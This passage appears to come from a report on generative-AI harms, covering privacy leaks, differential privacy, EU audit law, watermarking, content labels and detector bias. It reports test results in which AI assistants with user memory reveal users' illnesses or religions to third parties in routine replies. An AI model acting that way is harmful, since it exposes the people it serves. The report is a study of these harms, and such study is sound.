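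Fairness training discourages a model from using race or sex in a decision, but a model that ignores someone's sex when it ranks job applicants can still state it correctly when a user asks. Explanations are more useful. Staab and colleagues asked the models for the reasoning behind each guess, and a person could do the same with a draft post to find out which phrase reveals personal information.

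### What users type

Some leaks don't involve the model's output. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, list the exposure of more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok through public links. They also report that, as of September 2025, clicking thumbs up or down could let OpenAI and Anthropic keep a conversation or use it for training even if the user had opted out. Bias tests would not find these problems, nor would a fairness penalty fix them. As part of the transparency remedy, a plain notice of what a company keeps at least lets users decide what to type.

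Researchers have paid uneven attention to these harms. Mireshghallah and Li found that 92% of 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 dealt with memorization or cryptographic protection of chats. Fewer than 8% covered inferred traits, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered facts about a person.

AI assistants that remember their users and write to other people on their behalf create a newer risk. If an assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the colleague arranging the trip may guess that the user has diabetes. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with invented users. The researchers gave each assistant a memory that included records hinting at one sensitive trait, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble, and had it answer a routine message. A second model read only the message and the reply,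 and made three guesses at the trait. The researchers then subtracted the rate of correct guesses without the sensitive records in memory from the rate with them.

| Model | Trait named, ordinary instructions | Trait guessed, ordinary instructions | Trait named, privacy instructions | Trait guessed, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
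| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When instructed to protect privacy, three of the assistants almost never named the trait, but their replies still gave it away in 16% to 25% of cases. These figures overstate the risk from a single reply, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait. The test included only tasks that the assistants could complete without revealing the trait, so the leaks were avoidable. For instance, an assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine.

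Paired-input tests, a method from bias research, can also be used to test privacy. Comparing replies with and without the sensitive records measures what the replies reveal instead of whom they favour.

### Output filters and unlearning

A developer who knows that a model has memorized personal data can add an output filter, which compares each answer with the training data and blocks exact copies. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which a filter blocked every exact copy, but the model still output memorized information when the prompt asked for a slightly different style. For example, a filter that searches for a phone number in digits could miss the same number written out in words.

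Unlearning tries to remove the data from the model itself. The surest method is to train a new model without the data, but nobody can afford to do that for every deletion request. A cheaper method continues training the existing model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text and keep it good at everything else:

minimize L(text to keep) − λ × L(text to forget)

Here L is the prediction error and λ sets how strongly the model is pushed to forget. If λ is too high, the model also loses abilities it should keep.

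A high error on the unwanted text doesn't prove that the information is gone. The model may only have stopped completing one wording, which was also the filter's weakness. Luo and colleagues also note that methods for editing leaked details out of a model assume that the model memorized them, but if it inferred an address from a name, there is no stored copy to delete. A convincing test would use details that can't be inferred from the prompt, then try to recover them with new wordings and after further training.

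### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy prevents memorization instead of trying to undo it. It puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained model does. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

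With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so leaving δ aside, no result of training can be more than 7.4 times as likely with a given example in the data as without it. How sure an attacker can become that a text was in the training data depends on what they already suspect. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance could become at most 88% sure by studying the model (7.4 / 8.4). Someone who starts at 0.1% could reach only about 0.7%.

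Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out the usual training method:

1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. For each example, calculate its gradient, the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
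5. Adjust the weights by a small multiple of the result, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Clipping limits how far any single example can move the model, and added noise hides its remaining influence. Larger batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In 2025, Google released the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained with ε ≤ 2 on batches of about 518,000 text sequences. To test for memorization, the researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorization, even when they allowed small differences, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had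 memorized some text.

The protection came at a high cost in ability:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2 (2019), 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

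The loss was largest for general knowledge, probably because many facts appear only a few times in the training data and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few examples. Some of the gap may instead come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's data and older design. Google's researchers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. In May 2026, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) described VaultGemma as the only public language model pretrained with differential privacy.

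The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. If someone's address appears in three sequences, the permitted ratio rises from e² to e⁶, or about 400. Some documents could also appear in the training mix up to seven times. The method therefore gives much stronger protection to a secret mentioned once than to an address that appears across the web.

Training with differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when the model was first trained. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims about AI topics were supported. This fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and to 31.6%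 with the stricter ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% for a model that had never seen the articles.

These differences are modest, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for AI topics. The software that checked the claims also agreed only loosely with people, but human raters also found more unsupported claims after private training. The loss was larger for VaultGemma, which was trained privately from the start. When these models had not learned a fact, they tended to write something false rather than leave it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A hospital that adopts private training to protect its patients' records may therefore get a model that makes more mistakes in their discharge summaries.

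### Why small groups can lose most

The clipping and noise used in differentially private training don't affect all groups equally. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on handwritten digits, cutting the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500. A model trained without differential privacy still recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 77% for eights and 98% for twos.

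Rare examples produce larger gradients because the model has not yet learned to handle them. Early in training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for eights and less than 3 for common digits. If single examples had gradients of those lengths, a clipping limit of 1 would keep more than a third of a common digit's gradient but only a twelfth of an eight's. With two or three eights in a batch of 256, the noise can easily outweigh what is left. The same pattern appeared in face images, where accuracy fell more for people with darker skin, and in tweets, where it fell more for African-American English.

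Later researchers have disputed how unavoidable this gap is. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 argument that it appears mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for non-private training. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple networks, traces the gap to clipping, unequal amounts of data and differences in how easy each group's features are to learn. Better settings can reduce the damage from clipping but can't add data for groups that have too little.

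Differential privacy can also leave some groups at higher privacy risk than others, according to *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025). The paper's modified training method narrows that gap with a slight loss of accuracy, but any unfairness in the model's predictions remains.

For language models, the results are mixed. Tenorio and colleagues found that VaultGemma had a weaker preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites than two ordinary Gemma models did, but this advantage did not carry over reliably to the text it wrote, its predictions about income, credit and reoffending, or its answers to BBQ questions. They also cite a 2024 study in which adding differential privacy in later training made stereotyped output more common, because examples that contradicted the stereotype had less influence. VaultGemma is a single small model, but the results give developers no reason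 to expect that protecting privacy will also make a model fair.

### Sensitive data for bias audits in the EU

Bias audits create the opposite conflict, because they need data that privacy law restricts. As *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* summarizes, the GDPR prohibits organizations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but not sex or age, so a European bank can compare its treatment of men and women more easily than its treatment of Christians and Muslims.

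Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception allowing developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The European Commission proposed extending this exception to developers and users of all AI systems and models, according to the Council of the EU. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and limit it to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

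The final text gave something to both sides. The European Union's 2026 regulation deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Developers of high-risk systems keep their exception. Organizations that use such systems now have one too, as do developers and users of other AI systems and models, which brings in general-purpose chatbots. For these newcomers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case, the organization must meet six conditions:

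- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
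- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The regulation's reasoning is that bias can also come from the organization using a system, and from systems outside the high-risk category. Article 4a already applies, so developers can test before the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. It only gives the newly included organizations permission, and explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias.

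Two of the conditions could make good audits harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to leave little room for an independent auditor, unless regulators treat the auditor as part of the organization. The deletion rule protects applicants, but an employer repeating an audit after a model update may have to collect the data again.

The first condition matters most for the choice of test. A paired-input test uses invented applicants, so it needs no data on real people's religion, and an organization that wants to run only that test would struggle to justify collecting such data. But a paired-input test misses proxies. An auditor has to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a penalty for career breaks or certain postcodes falls mainly on one ethnic group.

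### Inferred labels and synthetic data

An auditor who can't ask people about their ethnicity can estimate it from surnames and addresses. Even fairly accurate estimates can hide a large gap when the group is small. Suppose a bank has 900 applicants from a majority and 100 from a minority, and approves 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. Software labels 90% of each group correctly, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the bank's decisions:

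| Label | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 810 | 10 | 405 + 3 = 408 | 49.8% |
| "Minority" | 90 | 90 | 45 + 27 = 72 | 40.0% |

Half the people labelled as minority applicants belong to the majority, so the measured gap is about 10 points when the real one is 20. Labelling mistakes may also be related to the bank's decisions. If the software recognizes minority applicants mainly in poor neighbourhoods, and the bank rejects more people from those neighbourhoods, the measured gap could be too large instead.

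Privacy advocates also object to estimating someone's ethnicity or religion. An estimate attached to a named person may itself count as sensitive data, in which case the legal restriction on such data would still apply.

Synthetic data replaces real records with artificial ones, produced by a generative model that has learned the patterns in the real data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, warn that synthetic data is not private by default, since the generator can memorize real people's records. Developers can train the generator with differential privacy, but the added noise makes the synthetic data less accurate. If accuracy falls most for small groups, as it did with the handwritten eights, auditors using the synthetic data could miss the bias they were looking for.

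Developers can produce fair synthetic data by constraining the generator so that, for example, loan approval no longer depends on ethnicity. Such data may help train a model, but it is useless for checking whether the bank discriminated, because the generator has removed the evidence. Van Breugel and van der Schaar add that a model trained on data that looks fair can still make unfair predictions for real applicants. The constraint can also remove useful information along with the bias. Building the generator requires real records, often with the sensitive traits included, so synthetic data reduces how many people see those records, but someone must still collect them.

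### When explanations expose data

An explanation of a decision can reveal other people's records. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant in a small town. She asks what would have got it approved, and the bank's software shows her the most similar applicant it approved: a credit score of 612, debts of 31% of income and the same postcode. She may recognize a neighbour. The bank can avoid this by describing an invented application that its model would approve, which is just as informative about her own chances.

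The risk is greater when outsiders can request many detailed explanations and combine them, so Mohammad and Bayazıt's system shares only part of each one. Tools that translate a model's activations into text raise a different problem, because they create a readable record of traits a user may never have disclosed.

Differential privacy helps with some of these leaks. Its guarantee covers anything someone calculates from the trained model alone, however many explanations they request. It does not cover an explanation that uses data from a real applicant's file, because that data comes from the bank's records, not the model.

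## Misleading content: labels, detectors and explanations

While protecting privacy mostly means stopping information from spreading, countering misleading content requires more information about where a text or picture came from and whether its claim is true. Most transparency measures now in use cover only where the content came from.

### Mistakes and deception

Generative AI can mislead people through hallucination or deliberate misuse. A chatbot that gives a patient an invented dose for a real drug has hallucinated, while an image generator that fakes a picture of an explosion for a fraudster has done what its user asked. Yang and colleagues treat hallucination as a problem in the model itself and leave deliberate misuse to separate research. Deception can do damage quickly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites a generated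 image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market.

Bias tests and fairness training do little about either problem. A test could show that a chatbot makes more medical errors in Romanian than in English, but not whether a particular dose is right. A model trained to treat groups equally can still give all of them the same wrong dose, and equal treatment is irrelevant to a fake picture of an explosion that shows no people. A crude diversity rule can even add falsehoods, as Gemini's historical images showed. Of the three remedies, only transparency helps directly. A cited source can help the patient check the dose, and a mark of origin can show that the picture of the explosion came from an image generator.

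### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal placed in generated content so that software can recognize it. In text, the signal lies in the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which either "overcast" or "grey" would fit.

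OpenAI calls its method textGrain. At each step, the system creates several adjusted versions of the probabilities, each favouring different words. A secret key selects one version, and the model makes its random choice from that. Here is a simplified example with two versions and invented figures:

| | "overcast" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Version A | 80% | 20% |
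| Version B | 40% | 60% |

If the key selects each version half the time, the model still writes "overcast" 60% of the time, so readers notice nothing. But the model picks the favoured word 80% of the time under version A and 60% under version B, or 70% on average. Someone writing without the key would match its favourite only half the time, by luck. A detector that has the key counts the matches. With m matches in n choices, the test statistic is

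z = (m − n/2) / √(n/4)

With a threshold of 2.33, the detector falsely flags about 1% of unmarked texts. A watermarked passage with 50 such choices would typically contain 35 matches, giving z = 2.8, and would be flagged. With 20 choices and 14 matches, z is only 1.8 and the passage is not flagged. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If an editor replaces half of the 50 words, the expected number of matches falls to 30 and z to 1.4. In a longer text with 200 choices, replacing half the words would still leave z at 2.8.

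Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind. The key and the few preceding words replace the random number that would otherwise determine the next word. Neither method can leave much of a watermark when only one word is right. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code also offers few free choices.

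OpenAI found that watermarking made no difference on its benchmarks beyond the usual variation between runs, and didn't change how often ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-down. Some critics argue that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says quality suffers only in very short texts. The code therefore doesn't require watermarks in outputs under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

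Detectors can miss much of the watermarked text they are tested on, so a detector's failure to find a watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote something. OpenAI tested textGrain on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector recognized 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI can strengthen the signal for languages with low rates, and did so for those below 60%.

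The presence of a watermark can also mislead, because a watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that drafts press officers wrote themselves could end up with an AI signature even if the officers used Claude only to clean up, translate or format them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable pattern, but concedes that translation can leave one because Claude chooses every word.

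Most readers can't use AI developers' own text detectors. OpenAI accepts applications for its detector from research and academic institutions, among others. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic offers its own in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and universities. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a developer can comply in full while the person who receives the content learns nothing.

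### Signed records attached to files

Images and other files can also carry provenance data, signed information that records how someone made and edited the file. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. The software that creates a picture records the tool and the date, then uses a secret key to compute a signature from both the record and the picture. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record. Cameras can sign their photographs in the same way, so the standard can also support the claim that a picture is genuine.

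The record is easily lost because screenshots don't copy it and many websites remove it on upload. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore describes a second layer for images, an invisible SynthID watermark in the pixels. The watermark holds less information than the record but is more likely to survive a screenshot. Unlike the text detectors, OpenAI's tool for checking images and audio is open to the public. If the tool finds no mark, it doesn't report whether the file is AI-generated.

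Even an intact record shows only a file's history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes this from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A genuine photograph of a 2015 flood would have a valid signature even if someone posted it as a picture of a flood yesterday. The date in the record could reveal the deception, but only if the platform kept the record and showed it.

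### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made some of this compulsory since 2 August 2026.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a system that talks to people | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Developer of a generative system | Mark its text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them | Standard edits, short texts, code and translations |
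| Organization that uses AI to make a deepfake | Visibly disclose that AI made or altered it | Lighter rules for art, satire and fiction |
| Organization that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

The law firm Reed Smith notes that the final guidance added several of the exceptions to marking, including the one for translations. Anthropic marks translations anyway. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles something real, such as a person, place or event, and that people would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

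Developers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Those that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent also took effect on that date, with fines of up to €35 million or 7%. Labelling those images would not remedy the harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing they are real.

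The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to meet the duties on marking and labelling. It is voluntary and adds no obligations, but companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance more simply. About 190 organizations had signed by mid-August, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a requirement for developers to combine several layers of marking. The Commission's code also offers publishers an optional EU icon in three variants.

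Article 50 leaves a large gap on deception because it doesn't apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drowning in AI Slop* that this exemption could cover a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media. Labelling these deepfakes therefore depends largely on the platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so, but it does not strictly oblige them to use labels.

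### How much platforms label

In 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All of it carried standard provenance signals that the platforms could have read. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads and commonly removed the signals afterwards, so anyone who downloaded a picture could no longer check its provenance.

The researchers also collected 10,722 posts on risky topics and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the posts the experts identified as deepfakes had a platform label. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The definition of a deepfake covered realistic fakes made with any technique, potentially including video-game footage, so some of the unlabelled posts may not have involved AI. The sample also came from keyword searches, so the 33% figure does not apply to everything on the platforms.

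Coverage seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms themselves applied a greater share of the labels than in earlier audits, where the people who posted the content applied most of them. They cite another 2026 test, with content from Meta, Google and OpenAI, in which YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

Someone who wants to deceive people can easily avoid most automatic labels. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that nine platforms say they look for signals that AI tools attach when they generate content. A person can avoid that check by taking a screenshot or using a tool that attaches no signals. Some platforms also use software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself, which creates a risk that people will be falsely accused of using AI. Three platforms tell users that they cannot remove an automatic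 label, and only one of the three offers an appeal.

### What labels do to belief

A label that appears where it should may still not have the intended effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half of the posts made a true claim and half a false one, and within each half, half of the images were AI-generated. One group saw no labels. A second saw a correct label on every AI image, and in a third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled. Participants judged whether each claim was true. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that didn't:

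| Claim | Image | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | More |
| True | AI-generated | Fewer |
| False | Made by a person | Fewer |
| True | Made by a person | No clear change |

People correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often with a label (84.9% of the time) than without one (82.1%). The rest of the table shows that labels also misled people, who treated them as a sign that the claim was false. They doubted true claims that had a label and were more inclined to believe false claims that had none.

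To measure the net effect, the researchers used sensitivity, a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, F is the share of false claims that they believe, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A person who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. Labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

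There are two plausible reasons why unlabelled falsehoods gain credibility. People may assume that the platform has checked everything and labelled whatever is false. Or the labels may draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, partial labelling is a particular problem, because the labels on other posts make an unlabelled deepfake more believable. The group with mislabelled posts was indeed worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than the group with correct labels.

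The conditions were artificial because the researchers told people to look for false claims, and someone scrolling through a feed probably pays less attention. The researchers also had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with realistic AI images. But the loss of trust in labelled content also appears elsewhere. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of the UK population, which provides better evidence than a sample of volunteers from an online panel. People rated an article as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI, though the label's other effects were limited.

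Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust in honest creators, a penalty that deceivers avoid by hiding it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. One creator interviewed for the paper had not disclosed small AI edits to magazine images, and worried that a label would make viewers assume AI had made the whole post.

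More detailed labels may help with that misunderstanding. LeeYouk built a system in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. In a small trial, the 15 viewers used this information and became more aware of partial edits. However, approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the picture. This seems reasonable because a creator can be open about the editing and still be wrong about the event. In an earlier experiment that LeeYouk cites, detailed disclosures in news articles made readers check sources more but trust the articles less.

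Labels could instead warn that a post may mislead. According to LeeYouk, earlier research found such warnings better suited than labels that only say AI was involved to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The warnings can also apply to a real photograph with a false caption. But someone has to establish that the post is misleading, since a watermark can't show that.

In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of those who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. The researchers recommend explaining to users that a label indicates origin, not falsehood, and finding ways to certify authentic content. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos with the right provenance data. Such notices might also help counter false claims that genuine evidence is AI-generated.

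### Detectors need bias tests too

When a text or video has no mark, people often turn to detectors, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. A meta-analysis that LeeYouk cites found that unaided people were not significantly better than chance at spotting deepfakes. But detectors are also used to make decisions about people, and their mistakes can fall more heavily on some groups.

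Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 5%. A detector catches 90% of those and falsely flags 2% of the essays that students wrote themselves:

AI-written and flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45

Student-written and flagged: 0.02 × 950 = 19

Share of accusations that are right: 45 / (45 + 19) = 70%

If the false-alarm rate were 10% for students writing in a second language and everything else stayed the same, the detector would falsely flag 95 essays instead of 19, and only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, would be correct. A teacher who trusted the flags because the detector was usually correct would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the essays flagged in this group.

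Concern about detectors' bias against non-native English speakers dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of these writers' English essays as AI-written. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. Later results are mixed. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and found nearly perfect accuracy with no bias against non-native speakers. In December 2025, Kevin Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detectors on student essays. The biases varied between detectors, but essays by English-language learners were more likely to be flagged as AI-written, especially when the learners were not White. Human judges were poor at identifying AI-written essays but showed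 no significant bias.

The GRE result shows that developers can avoid the bias by training a detector on the kind of writing it will check, but not that a general-purpose detector is safe for a school to use. A school could test one on essays that its students wrote under supervision or before chatbots were available, and compare the false-alarm rates of different groups. Equal false-alarm rates are the half of equalized odds that concerns students who wrote their own essays. The school would also need to compare how many AI-written essays the detector misses, because a detector that never flags anyone has equal false-alarm rates.

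Deepfake detectors need the same comparison. In 2021, Loc Trinh and Yan Liu found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender. Those detectors are old, but Yang and colleagues still list the fairness of AI-content detection as an open problem.

Watermarks reduce one source of this bias, because a detector that looks for a secret key doesn't depend on how simple the vocabulary is, but they may introduce another. A student who drafts an essay in Romanian and has Claude translate it will hand in a watermarked text, although the ideas and arguments are the student's own. If a school treats every watermark as proof of cheating, students who use AI for help with language will be accused more often than their classmates.

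### Explanations that persuade and sources that help

Labels and detectors don't help a patient who already knows that an answer came from a chatbot and wants to know whether the dose is right. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer doesn't settle the question, because a language model can produce as fluent an explanation for a false claim as for a true one.

In a 2025 experiment, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested how AI explanations affect belief in true and false news headlines. Some participants saw only an AI system's verdict on a headline, and others also saw an explanation. When the verdict was wrong, adding a deceptive explanation increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than the verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations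 were less convincing when their logic didn't support the verdict.

The explanations in that experiment were meant to deceive, but unintended errors can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 80 people checked factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when it was wrong. Showing explanations both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but people who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those using a search engine.

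Cited sources seem to work better than explanations. In an experiment published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A model can cite sources that do not exist or do not support its claim. Readers can discover either error by looking up the source, whereas a fluent paragraph without citations gives them no source to check. In the loan decisions, the danger was that the stated reasons were not the ones that drove the outcome. For a factual claim, how the model reached its answer hardly matters, because readers can check the claim itself. A patient can check an invented dose against the drug's official leaflet, even if the model's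 account of its reasoning is entirely false.
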